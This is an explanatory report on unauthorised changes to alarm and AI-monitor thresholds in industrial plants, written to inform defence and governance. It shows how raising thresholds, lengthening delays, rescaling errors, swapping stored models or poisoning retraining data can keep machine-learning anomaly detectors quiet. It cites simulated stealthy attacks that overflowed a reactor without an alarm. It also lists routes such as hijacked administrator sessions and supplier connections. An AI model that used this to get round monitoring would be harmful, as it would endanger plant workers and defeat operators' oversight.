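# Unauthorised changes to alarm and control thresholds in AI-monitored industrial processes

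## Alarm and decision thresholds in an AI-monitored plant, and who may change them

In refineries, chemical works, power stations and water plants, sensors report temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. Software compares each reading with stored numbers, called thresholds, to decide whether to move a valve, sound an alarm or shut the process down. A person who changes a threshold changes what the plant does, or what its staff find out, without touching a pipe or a pump. The change is unauthorised if that person had no right to make it, or had the right but acted outside the approval that the plant requires.

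Engineers call the computers and devices that do this work operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. In some plants, an AI monitor now runs beside the older equipment. It gives each new reading an anomaly score, which measures how far the reading is from normal, and reports a fault when the score passes a decision threshold.

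### One temperature, from sensor to AI monitor

In a hypothetical reactor that should run at 150 °C, a probe in the wall produces an electrical signal, and a transmitter converts it into degrees using a calibrated range. If the range is wrong, every device that receives the reading compares its threshold with a false temperature.

The reading goes first to a controller. In a small plant this may be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a type of industrial computer; large plants link many controllers into a distributed control system. The controller has a setpoint, here 150 °C, and opens the cooling valve a little when the reading rises above it. Operators routinely change setpoints, but only within limits. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, advises plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to let operators make changes within established ranges of pressure, temperature and flow,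 and to require written review and approval for changes outside them.

At 160 °C an alarm sounds in the control room. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) describes an alarm as a deliberate interruption, and a meaningful one calls for the operator to act. The alarm threshold must therefore leave enough time to act before the situation gets worse. Alarm standards often call this threshold the alarm's "setpoint", which can be confused with the controller's target.

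If the operator does not lower the temperature, a separate safety system stops the feed at 175 °C, the trip point. Similarly, the safety consultancy exida describes safe operating limits as the points where troubleshooting ends and predetermined actions bring the process to a safe state.

A database called a historian stores the plant's readings. To save space, many historians record a new value only when it differs from the last recorded one by more than a set amount, such as half a degree. An AI monitor that takes its data from the historian therefore never receives smaller fluctuations.

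The AI monitor assesses the temperature together with other measurements, such as coolant flow and feed rate. A reading of 155 °C is well below the alarm threshold, but it is unusual if the cooling valve is already wide open and the feed rate is low. The anomaly score might then be 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor would report a fault if its decision threshold were 0.8, but not if it were 0.9.

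| Stage | Number that decides | Where it usually sits | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Calibrated range | Transmitter | Instrument technician |
| Controller | Setpoint (150 °C) | Controller memory | Operator, within limits that a control engineer sets |
| Alarm display | Alarm threshold (160 °C) | Controller, alarm server or display software | Control engineer or designated administrator |
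| Safety system | Trip point (175 °C) | Separate safety controller | Safety or control engineer, after formal review |
| Data store | Smallest change recorded (0.5 °C) | Historian | Administrator |
| AI monitor | Decision threshold (0.8) | The model's configuration, on site or with the supplier | Data scientist or supplier |

The last column describes good practice, but actual practice varies between plants. MITRE's *Modify Alarm Settings* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, recommends that only designated administrators or engineers be able to change alarm thresholds, but not every system enforces this. Administrators look after accounts and servers and should not decide how hot a reactor may get, yet their access often lets them change most of the numbers in the table.

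The decision threshold has the least clearly defined owner. A data scientist usually chooses it after trials on past data, a supplier may retune it later, and the control engineer responsible for the alarm at 160 °C may never have seen it. Its location also varies, since CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists uses of AI at every level from the controller to the business network.

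### Where plants use AI monitors, and whether they advise or act

At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a pilot that began in October 2024 applied Honeywell's models to the delayed coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil with heat. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports that the models predicted dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, which gives operators time to cut steam to less critical equipment before a compressor trips. The pilot also offers guidance on alarms from more than 300 measuring points in the unit, based on past events and responses. TotalEnergies' specialists approved this guidance before it was offered. The pilot's tools only give advice. The results, which a TotalEnergies engineer presented at Honeywell's user conference, are modest. Operators had acted on at least two of the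 steam alerts, and the refinery dropped a model for predicting when to switch coking drums because switching also depended on conditions outside the model.

Albemarle, a specialty chemicals company, runs thousands of models in real time across five continents to predict equipment failures, quality problems and lost production, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*. The models use principal component analysis, an old statistical method that finds how many measurements normally move together, so that a reading that breaks the pattern stands out. Each model needs a cut-off for when to flag a reading, so someone has to maintain thousands of cut-offs.

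Other AI systems control the process directly, as several agents now do for acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to an announcement by their supplier, Yokogawa (2025). Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system, so that the plant's safety functions still apply. It reports 10 to 15 percent less use of steam and of amine, the solvent that absorbs the gas, and far less manual intervention by operators. These are a supplier's initial results, and the agents optimise a process rather than look for faults.

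The platform that Honeywell (2026) demonstrated at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, is closer to fault monitoring. It makes both recommendations and automated decisions about abnormal situations, and in several pilots its predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. Honeywell calls the Ruwais work a live proof of concept, which is some way short of routine operation.

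If someone raises the decision threshold of an advisory monitor, the operator loses an early warning, but the ordinary alarm at 160 °C and the trip at 175 °C remain. If the monitor controls the plant, the same edit changes what the plant does. *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes AI controllers that start by giving recommendations and take control later, so the effect of a threshold edit can change over a system's life. Neither Control Global nor Yokogawa reports who may change the limits in the systems at Port Arthur and Fadhili.

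### Silencing an alarm without touching its threshold

ISA's *Applying alarm management*, from the professional society behind the main US alarm standard, describes a basic alarm as a trigger value plus one or more of an on-delay, an off-delay and a deadband.

The extra settings prevent chattering, in which an alarm repeatedly sounds and clears because the temperature is hovering around its 160 °C threshold. Emerson's *Suppressing Plant Alarms* defines chattering as more than four alarms within 60 seconds. With a deadband of 2 °C, the alarm sounds at 160 °C and clears only once the temperature falls below 158 °C. With an on-delay of ten seconds, the alarm sounds only after the temperature has stayed above 160 °C for that long. An off-delay keeps the alarm active for a while after the temperature has come back down.

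With a deadband of 15 °C, a high-temperature alarm set at 160 °C clears only below 145 °C. If the reactor normally runs at 150 °C, the alarm stays active after it first sounds, so no new alarm sounds the next time the reactor overheats. Emerson warns against setting a deadband that reaches into the measurement's long-term average. A long on-delay can also leave operators without a warning. With a ten-minute delay, a nine-minute excursion triggers no alarm, and a fast one may reach the trip point before the alarm sounds.

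Suppression hides the alarm altogether. The control logic may do this by design, for example by turning off a low-temperature alarm while the reactor is shut down for cleaning. An operator can also suppress a nuisance alarm manually by "shelving" it, normally for a limited time. In all these cases the stored threshold is still 160 °C, so an inspector who compared only thresholds with the approved baseline (the record of what each setting should be) would find nothing wrong.

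AI monitors can have similar settings, such as a rule that the score must stay high for several readings in a row, or a maintenance mode that mutes reports. Staff can also switch the software off, and sometimes should. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, told Chemical Processing that an operator who sees something the software cannot explain "is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. Whether switching off an AI monitor is misconduct therefore depends on what the plant has authorised.

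### Why freezing the thresholds is no answer

Plants change too much for every threshold to be fixed and locked when they open. If the reactor's owner introduces a product that needs 165 °C, the old alarm at 160 °C would sound throughout normal production, and an AI monitor trained on the old product would probably give high scores to normal readings. OSHA lists new products among the ordinary causes of change, along with different raw materials, catalysts and production rates.

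Sensors also drift as they wear. A probe that reads 3 °C too high will trigger the alarm at a true temperature of 157 °C. The proper fix is to recalibrate or replace the probe, but if that has to wait for the next shutdown, an engineer may have good reason to adjust the alarm threshold temporarily.

Operators at the Petromidia refinery in Romania routinely faced floods of alarms, some of which stayed active even in normal operation. Engineers from the refinery's maintenance company and the supplier Emerson identified the most troublesome alarms and reviewed proposed changes to alarm limits, priorities and suppression. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) reports that alarm rates came within the recommended range. The case for such work is strong, since an operator flooded with alarms will miss the one that matters.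 But a plant could also cut its alarms by 95 percent by loosening every threshold, so only a review of each change can distinguish sound alarm management from negligence.

Management of change is the procedure for that review. For US plants with highly hazardous chemicals it is a legal duty. Before any change other than a like-for-like replacement, OSHA requires the employer's written procedure to address:

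- the technical basis for the change;
- its impact on safety and health;
- any modifications to operating procedures;
- the time period that the change needs;
- the authorisation that it requires.

OSHA's guidance explicitly includes changes to alarms, interlocks (logic that blocks an unsafe action) and computer programs among those the rule covers. A checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor change that everyone understands, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The guidance's strongest warning is about temporary changes, which have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets a time limit and monitors it. *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion*, training material funded by an OSHA grant, adds changes to process limits, running with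 safety systems out of service, and anything that "feels" like a change.

The rule dates from 1992 and does not mention AI models. A plant could reasonably treat a new decision threshold as a revision to a computer program or a change to an alarm. But a data scientist who retunes a model every month may well think of this as model maintenance, and never see the form a control engineer would have to fill in.

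### Three kinds of unauthorised change, and the motives behind them

Suppose the alarm threshold on the reactor goes from 160 °C to 170 °C without authorisation. This can happen in three ways.

A mistake in the account settings may let an operator make edits that the plant reserves for engineers, but the operator still has no right to make them. A control engineer whose job includes adjusting alarms may make a change without getting approval. An intruder with a stolen password, or a colleague at a workstation that an engineer left unlocked, may also use another person's access. When that access belongs to an administrator, security staff speak of a compromised administrator.

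These cases need different remedies. Correct permissions would have stopped the operator, but not the engineer, who needs those permissions for legitimate work, or the intruder, whom the system treats as the administrator. The records also attribute the intruder's change to an innocent person.

All this assumes that the plant has rules about who may change alarm settings. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists alarm settings that change from one operator to the next among common problems, and attributes this to missing management-of-change procedures. Without such procedures, it is hard to call any particular change unauthorised, because nobody has decided whose approval it needs.

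The motive for a change is separate from whether it was authorised. The engineer on the night shift most likely acted for convenience, to quiet a nuisance alarm. An engineer with approval for 162 °C who types 172 °C by mistake has made an unauthorised change without meaning to. A saboteur may enter the same number in the hope that the reactor will overheat unnoticed. The kind of change doesn't establish the motive either, because people borrow a colleague's login to save time as well as to do harm, and an engineer authorised to adjust alarms can be the saboteur.

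The reactor responds to 170 °C in the same way in each case, but the change is likely to come to light differently. Someone who acted for convenience may mention it at the shift handover. Someone who mistyped does not know there is anything to mention, and a saboteur has reason to conceal it.

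## What moving a threshold does to an AI monitor

An AI monitor reports a fault when a reading's anomaly score exceeds the decision threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings it reports as faults, and its missed-fault rate is the share of real faults it fails to report. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the missed-fault rate. Lowering both at once requires a better model or better sensors.

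### Why a harmful change first looks like an improvement

Suppose the monitor on the reactor scores one reading a minute, on an open-ended scale rather than from 0 to 1. In normal running, the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A partly blocked cooling line produces scores with a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. The two curves overlap, so every threshold leaves some scores on the wrong side. If τ is the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

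- false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(τ)
- missed-fault rate = Φ(τ − 3)

| Decision threshold | Normal readings that cause a false alarm | False alarms | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 33 a day | 16% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 9 a day | 31% |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 2 a day | 50% |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 1 every three days | 69% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3.5 spares the operators about 970 false alarms in the first month. If the cooling line blocks six times a year, the monitor will miss about four of the blockages instead of one. But the first missed blockage may be months away, and the monitor won't report it. Until then, the change looks like good maintenance, and the operators may well welcome it.

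To tell the two apart, the plant needs the missed-fault rate, which is much harder to measure than the number of false alarms. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) points out that industrial equipment rarely fails, so almost all monitoring data come from healthy running.

The table gives each fault a single score, but a blockage that lasts an hour produces 60. If these scores varied independently, the monitor would probably report the blockage within a few minutes, even with a threshold of 3.5. More likely, a mild blockage scores low the whole time, and if the threshold is above those scores, the monitor misses the blockage for as long as it stays mild.

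Lowering the threshold can do harm too. At a threshold of 1, the monitor would raise about 228 false alarms a day, or one every six minutes, and the operators would soon ignore it or switch it off. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes attacks that aim for this by feeding a learning system so much nonsense that its operator has to turn it off.

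### How far a process can go without an alarm

The chi-squared detector, which researchers have studied widely, shows what a threshold means in physical units. At each step, a model of the plant predicts every measurement from earlier measurements and from the controller's commands. The detector subtracts the predictions from the actual measurements, scales the errors by their expected spread, and squares and adds them. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds the threshold. In symbols, the score is z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the list of errors and Σ records how large each error normally is and which errors tend to occur together. For two measurements with unrelated errors, this is simply:

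z = (error₁ ÷ spread₁)² + (error₂ ÷ spread₂)²

If the errors follow bell curves, a reading taken during normal operation exceeds a threshold τ with probability e^(−τ/2). A threshold of 9.21 therefore gives false alarms on 1% of readings, or about 14 a day at one reading a minute. Raising the threshold to 20 cuts this to about one every 15 days, but it also lets the scaled error, √z, reach 4.5 instead of 3.0 before an alarm. If the model's temperature predictions are typically off by 1 °C and the coolant flow matches its prediction, the temperature can then be 4.5 °C away from its predicted value without an alarm, instead of 3.0 °C.

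Raising the threshold by 1.5 °C can let the real temperature move by much more than 1.5 °C. The model adjusts its predictions towards the measurements it receives, so if a false measurement drifts slowly from the true value, the prediction drifts with it. The difference between prediction and measurement stays small at every step while the real temperature moves further from the reported one.

Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for Suspicion*, simulated such an attack on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test model of a chemical plant. They set a chi-squared detector to give false alarms on 5% of readings. Their attacker knew the plant model and the threshold, and gradually lowered the reported liquid level in the reactor below the real one, so the controller kept raising the real level. The attack began at hour 30, and the reactor overflowed about 37 hours later without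 an alarm (34 hours, according to a caption in the paper). In a second simulation, the attacker falsified the reactor pressure, and damage followed after about 18 hours.

These simulations assume an unusually well-informed attacker, but they also use a detector that is too strict for a real plant. With a reading every 1.8 seconds, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 100 false alarms an hour. A working plant would need a higher threshold, which would let the attacker do more without being detected.

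Azzam and colleagues also tested an early-warning method, which calculates whether an undetected attack could bring the process to an unsafe state. It gave its most serious warning 19 hours before the overflow and 13 hours before the pressure damage. A lower-level warning was on for most of the time before the first attack began, so operators might learn to ignore it. The calculation uses the detector's threshold as an input. If someone raised the threshold in the detector but not in the calculation, the method would underestimate the danger.

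Azzam and colleagues kept one threshold throughout. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) varied it in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, using a room-sized water treatment plant. For each threshold, they measured the average time between false alarms and the furthest an undetected attack could push the process. In one tank, the inlet closes when the reported level reaches 0.8 m and the water overflows at 1.1 m, so an attacker has to hide a difference of 0.3 m. When the detector judged each error separately, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and these caused many false alarms.

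A detector that accumulates errors did much better. It keeps a running total S, which it updates with each new error:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + |error| − δ)

The allowance δ is slightly more than the usual error, so the total stays near zero in normal operation, but small errors that persist add up. With a threshold that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes, this detector still prevented the overflow. An attacker can let the total rise to just below the threshold only once, and must then keep every later error at or below δ. Over a long attack, an attacker would therefore gain more from raising δ than from raising the threshold.

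*Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) proves, for a standard linear model of a plant, that a lower threshold shrinks the set of states an attack can reach without raising an alarm. But engineers can have honest reasons to set a higher one. According to *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (2019), engineers who don't know exactly how the errors are distributed need a higher threshold to keep false alarms down, and so have to accept that larger attacks can go undetected. An insider who raises a threshold can give the same explanation, which may be true.

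### Other settings with the same effect

Like an ordinary alarm, an AI monitor can become less sensitive while its threshold stays at the approved value. Changing any of at least four other settings can hide the blocked cooling line.

The simplest case is the scaling of the sensor errors. If somebody doubles the expected spread of every measurement, every scaled error halves. For a monitor whose score is the scaled error itself, this has the same effect as raising the threshold from 2 to 4, and missed faults rise from 16% to 84%. A chi-squared detector squares the errors, so doubling the spreads has the same effect as multiplying the threshold by four.

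The second setting is the averaging window. Averaging the last ten scores smooths out random variation, which makes a long-lasting fault easier to recognise. But a five-minute blockage with scores around 3 raises a ten-minute average to only about 1.5. The average passes 2 only when at least seven of the ten scores come from the blockage.

An alarm delay has a similar effect. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) examines a detector that reports an attack only if every error in a window exceeds the threshold. If the reactor's monitor required five scores in a row above 2, false alarms would almost disappear. But if the scores varied independently from minute to minute, the monitor would miss 58% of five-minute blockages, because a single low score would prevent the report.

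Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured how the threshold and the delay affected drift detection in simulated robots whose sensor readings drifted gradually. The detectors almost never reported drift below a critical rate and almost always reported drift above it. In three of the four robots, doubling the threshold multiplied the critical rate by 1.3 to 2.6, and doubling the number of consecutive high scores required multiplied it by 1.2 to 1.4. The fourth robot's detectors raised too many false alarms for a clean comparison. One robot usually fell over before any detector reacted, so even a sensitive monitor may be too slow for a fragile process. The study used walking robots rather than chemical plants, and each run ended 700 steps after the drift began, so longer runs might have exposed some of the slower drifts.

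The fourth setting is the training data, though few people would think of it as a setting. Most monitors learn what is normal from a plant's past readings. If those readings include a fault, the monitor learns to treat the fault as normal. This can happen by accident, for example when someone exports a month of data from the historian and forgets that a pump was failing at the time.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on data from a water treatment testbed after adding attack records, labelled as normal, to the training data. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alerts that are correct. Adding attack records equal to 1% of the training data reduced the F1 of four detectors from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.44. Three of the four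 compare each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, so a few attack records are enough to make similar attacks look normal. In their worst tests, these three missed roughly 70% or more of attacks, compared with 14% to 23% when trained on clean data.

After the contamination, Ozbek and colleagues used clean, correctly labelled data to choose a new threshold for every detector, but the damage remained. A plant that restores the approved threshold may therefore still have a monitor that misses faults.

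Four other detectors lost little or nothing, including one based on principal component analysis, the method behind Albemarle's thousands of models. But these four missed between 29% and 42% of attacks even when trained on clean data. The test also added existing attack records rather than data designed to mislead a particular detector, so it doesn't show that they would withstand such data. Earlier research cited by Ozbek and colleagues did shift detectors based on principal component analysis by deliberate manipulation.

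### Thresholds that reset themselves

Some monitors change their own thresholds. The usual reason, given in *Catching Every Ripple* (2026), is that a fixed threshold no longer fits the scores when the data change. If wear in the reactor raised all normal scores by 1, a threshold of 2 would cause 228 false alarms a day instead of 33, and an engineer would have to adjust the threshold by hand.

A common rule sets the threshold at a percentile of recent scores. *EcoDefender* (2025), a monitor for the gateways that connect networked devices, does this with a sliding window and a fixed budget of alerts. Suppose the reactor's monitor sets its threshold at the 99.5th percentile, so it reports the highest 0.5% of scores. With only normal scores in the window, the threshold is 2.58 and the monitor misses 34% of blockages. If blockages then make up 1% of the records in the window, their high scores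 raise the threshold to about 3.18 without anyone editing it, and the monitor misses 57% of blockages.

The monitor can report only 0.5% of records, so it must miss at least half of the faulty records if 1% are faulty, and at least 90% if 5% are. It is therefore least sensitive when the plant is in the worst condition.

If the plant approved the rule, no one has made an unauthorised change here. The approved baseline then has to include the rule, with its percentile and window length, because the threshold will differ from day to day. Moving from the 99.5th to the 99.9th percentile can look like a trivial edit, but it raises the threshold from 2.58 to 3.09 in normal running and missed faults from 34% to 54%.

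*Catching Every Ripple* instead uses the threshold with the lowest expected cost, given how common anomalies are and how costly each kind of error is. In the reactor example, if one reading in a thousand is faulty and a missed fault costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is 2.27. Changing that cost ratio from 100 to 10 raises the threshold to 3.03 and the share of faults missed from 23% to 51%. A control engineer reviewing alarm settings could easily overlook the change, because a cost ratio looks like a business assumption.

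There is still a good case for adaptive thresholds. Jensen and colleagues tested an adaptive threshold in three industrial case studies, as part of a method that predicts each type of sensor reading from the others. The method made fault detection considerably more reliable when operating conditions differed from those in training, with the largest gains under the most difficult conditions. But *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, warns that random fluctuations in anomaly scores can move an adaptive threshold unnecessarily and make detection worse.

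A slow fault is a harder test. *Machine learning-based early incident detection system in a bakery plant's industrial network* (Amirkhanova, Prokopovych-Tkachenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that resets its threshold every ten minutes to react as fast as it can while keeping false alarms to 0.5% or less. In a simulated bakery, an attacker raised an oven's temperature setpoint by 0.5 °C a minute, to burn the bread without a sudden jump. The monitor detected the drift about 15 seconds after it began, when the setpoint would have risen by little more than 0.1 °C. The noise of a real oven sensor could easily hide a change that small. Because the detection also came well within a single ten-minute interval, the result doesn't show whether the threshold would have followed a drift that lasted for hours.

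### When the monitor learns that a fault is normal

Many monitors go further and retrain the whole model on recent data. This may be unavoidable, since Kravchik and colleagues cite a case where a testbed changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the first was useless on the second. But retraining can also lead the monitor to treat a gradual change as normal. AL-Madani, Shawahna and Qureshi (2019), in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Networks using Machine Learning*, warned that a patient attacker could alter the normal profile in this way. Their remedy includes a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme recent values before averaging the rest. This works against a few extreme values, but not when all the recent values have shifted a little, because then there are no outliers to discard.

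Retraining a detector only on data that caused no alarm does not always protect it from gradual manipulation. Kravchik and colleagues assumed this safeguard in their experiments, and their attack still succeeded on both artificial data and data from a real industrial system. The attacker falsified sensor readings in steps small enough to avoid an alarm, and each retraining made the next step look normal. Eventually the detector accepted a reading that it would have flagged at the start, such as a very low water level in a tank that was actually full. The attacker knew the detector completely, including its retraining schedule, which is a demanding assumption for an outsider but less so for an insider who helps to run it. A gradual fault, such as a cooling line that clogs over several months, can produce the same result without an attacker because it also changes the readings in small steps.

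Excluding very high scores from a threshold's update would have the same limitation, because it would keep out the scores from a sudden fault but not those from a slow one.

### What limits on automatic adjustment achieve

Kloft and Laskov calculated how far an attacker can shift a simple monitor by manipulating its data. The monitor treats a reading as normal if it lies within a fixed distance, the radius, of the average of recent readings, and the average moves with each reading it accepts. If the attacker supplies all the new data, the shift keeps growing in proportion to the amount supplied. If the attacker controls only a share ν of the data, the genuine readings pull the average back, and the expected shift levels off at ν/(1 − ν) of the radius, however long the attack lasts. This limit is about 5% of the radius if the attacker controls 5% of the data, 25% if they control 20%, and the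 whole radius if they control half.

As the average shifts, some honest readings fall outside the radius and cause false alarms. The calculation at first ignores this and assumes that the monitor accepts every honest reading. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the monitor return to a saved safe state and stop updating for a time if false alarms exceed a cap. With a cap of 1%, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can shift the average by at most 6.3% of the radius, so the monitor keeps most of its protection.

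The theory was tested on web traffic, where an attacker's requests are mixed with everyone else's. In a plant, however, someone who controls a temperature sensor can falsify every reading it sends, so ν is 100% and the formula gives no limit. The result is more reassuring about occasional bad records, such as those from an intermittent fault.

A fixed ceiling on the threshold gives a firmer guarantee. If the percentile rule in the reactor example may never set a threshold above 2.8, the monitor misses at most 42% of blockages, whatever data enters the window. However, the ceiling causes more false alarms when normal scores rise for legitimate reasons. If they rose by 0.5, the monitor would raise about 15 false alarms a day instead of the 7 that the rule allows, and an engineer would have to decide whether to lift the ceiling.

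The ceiling does not help if retraining lowers the scores that faults receive. A plant can detect this by keeping a set of recorded faults out of the training data and running the monitor on them after every update. Ozbek and colleagues similarly used uncontaminated test data to measure the damage from contaminated training. If the monitor reported 84 of 100 stored blockages last month and reports 43 today, it has become less sensitive, whether because of an edited threshold, a longer delay or retraining that gradually led the model to score blockages as normal.

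## How a threshold can be changed without authorisation

Running stored faults through the reactor's AI monitor can reveal that it has become less sensitive, but not who caused this or how. Someone who wants to raise the alarm threshold from 160 °C to 170 °C, or the decision threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, could use at least nine types of route. Each gets past a different safeguard, so closing one may do little to close the others.

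| Route | Safeguard it defeats | Trace it normally leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a current right | Management of change | An entry under the person's own name, with no matching approval |
| A former employee's access | Removal of access when people leave | An entry under the leaver's name, or under a shared account |
| Shared or default password | Individual accountability | An entry that identifies an account but not a person |
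| Stolen administrator session | Login checks | An entry under an innocent administrator's name, perhaps at an odd hour |
| Supplier's remote connection | The barrier between the plant and outside networks | A record of the connection, often without what happened during it |
| Replacement of a controller's project file | Limits on who may edit individual settings | A record of a file transfer, and a difference from the approved baseline |
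| Edit to an AI monitor's deployment configuration | The plant's procedure for alarm changes | A new version of a file on the data team's or supplier's system |
| Replacement of the stored model | Comparison of thresholds with the approved baseline | A model file that differs from the approved one |
| Changes to the retraining data | Limits on who may edit the threshold or the model | Altered records, and later a fall in the share of known faults reported |

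Traces of an unauthorised change exist only if the plant keeps the relevant records and the person who made the change cannot delete them, but administrators can often delete such records.

### Routes through ordinary accounts

If the software doesn't require an approval for each edit, a control engineer can raise the alarm threshold to 170 °C under their own login, and only the written procedure forbids it. Of the nine routes, this one leaves the best evidence, because the log should show the engineer's name, the time, and the old and new values. But the entry looks like a legitimate one, so somebody has to compare the log with the approvals to notice that an approval is missing.

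A former employee can still have access after leaving the job. The plant may close the person's own account but forget the remote-access software on a home laptop, a login to a supplier's website, or the password that the whole shift uses. The shared password is the most awkward to withdraw because the plant has to change it for everyone who still needs it. Former staff also remember which alarms matter and how the process behaves.

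Shared passwords persist partly because control rooms run day and night, and an operator who has to log in during an emergency loses time. But they make it harder to tell who changed a threshold. If the log shows only that the account "operator" raised the threshold at 03:10, the plant has to work out from the shift rota who was in the room, and if the password also works from outside, the rota isn't enough to identify the person. Default passwords, which a manufacturer sets before delivery, are worse, because people who have never worked at the plant may know them.

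After an administrator logs in, the system keeps a session open so that the administrator doesn't have to re-enter the password at every step. Someone who takes over that session, or sits down at the unlocked workstation, can use the administrator's rights to change a threshold. Multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, protects well against a stolen password but does much less once the administrator has given both proofs. The administrator named in the log may then have trouble showing that someone else made the change.

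Administrator access lets an intruder do more than change thresholds. According to the SANS Institute, a US security training organisation, many of the most disruptive OT incidents of 2025 involved no direct manipulation of controllers. The attackers targeted the systems around the controllers, including those that manage identities and logins, and the plants could no longer monitor or control their processes. An intruder with that much access may not need to edit an alarm threshold, so it would be wrong to treat threshold changes as the usual aim of such attacks.

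### Suppliers' connections and whole-file replacement

Plants open a way through their network defences so that suppliers can connect remotely to diagnose faults and update software. Anyone who takes over a supplier's account or computer can use the same route, and a supplier with many customers may have access to each of their plants. The SANS Institute reports that equipment vendors, engineering firms and system integrators (companies that assemble control systems from other firms' products) increasingly became targets.

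A basic record of a supplier's remote connection shows only when it began and ended, for example at 14:00 and 14:40. To learn that somebody changed a threshold at 14:25, the plant needs a session recording or a log on the controller itself. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a SANS Institute survey of 330 professionals (Christopher, 2025), found that no more than 13% had fully introduced session recording, and no more than 13% live approval, which requires someone at the plant to admit each connection. About 31% had no formal central inventory of their remote access points, or no inventory at all. A plant without such an inventory cannot be sure that it has closed a former supplier's connection, because it may not know that the connection exists.

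The main obstacle was a lack of staff, time or money, cited by 60%, followed by old equipment that does not work with the new controls, cited by 46%. The SANS Institute traces much of the exposure to changes that companies made during the pandemic. Al Lindseth, a consultant quoted in SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, recommends time limits on access and the ability to cut off a single connection without shutting down the system. Either would reduce the exposure while preserving remote support, which a small plant may depend on.

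A project file holds a controller's alarm thresholds and logic. Engineers usually edit a copy on a workstation and load it into the controller. Someone who loads a different file can change the threshold, the on-delay and the logic in one action, without using the screen where the plant restricts alarm edits. The controller may record that a new file was loaded, but not that the threshold rose from, for example, 160 °C to 170 °C. If the operators' display stores its own copy of the threshold, it may still show 160 °C.

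Engineers can also change thresholds this way by accident. Someone who repairs a pump's logic using a six-month-old copy of the file will undo every alarm change approved since that copy was made, and may not realise it. Comparing the running file with the approved baseline will reveal both deliberate and accidental changes, provided that nobody has replaced the baseline as well.

### Three routes into an AI monitor

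CISA warns that people can manipulate an AI system's data, models and deployment software to cause incorrect outcomes or bypass safety measures. The three AI routes in the table correspond to these parts.

The deployment configuration file sets which model the monitor loads, which decision threshold it applies and how many high scores in a row it requires. Changing the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 means editing one character. Software teams often keep such files in a system that stores every version with its author's name, which is a better record than many controllers keep. But the plant's control engineers may not have access to that system, or may not know that it holds anything like an alarm setting.

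Replacing the stored model can prevent an alarm while leaving the threshold at 0.8, if the new model gives a blocked cooling line a lower score than the approved model would. This can happen by accident, for example when somebody restoring a server after a failure loads last year's version. A plant can detect the replacement by comparing the file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with that of the approved file. The comparison shows only that the file has changed. A control engineer can see what is wrong with a setting of "170 °C", but can't tell what is wrong with a model by reading its internal numbers. CISA lists this difficulty among the risks of AI in OT because it makes errors harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit.

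Changes to the retraining data take effect only when the plant next retrains the model. The person who starts the retraining may be authorised and unaware of the problem, so their name in the log is little help in finding who changed the data. The tests with contaminated training data showed that restoring the approved threshold does not repair the model.

The store of training data is also a risk because, as CISA notes, gathering operational data in one place gives attackers material for a more targeted effect on the process. The simulated attacker who overflowed the Tennessee Eastman reactor without triggering an alarm knew the plant model and the detector's threshold. In a real plant, someone with no access to the controllers could get much of that knowledge from a data store and a copy of the monitor.

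CISA's advice for these routes is mostly that conventional measures such as access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems. It is difficult to get the plant to apply them to files its own engineers do not manage.

### Why the AI routes fall between teams

Suppose a data scientist raises the reactor monitor's decision threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 because operators have complained about false alarms. A colleague confirms that the software still runs and that false alarms fall, then approves the edit. This meets the data team's standards for a controlled change, but the plant has not authorised it. Nobody has asked how many minutes of warning the operators will lose or whether another alarm covers the same fault, which management of change is meant to establish.

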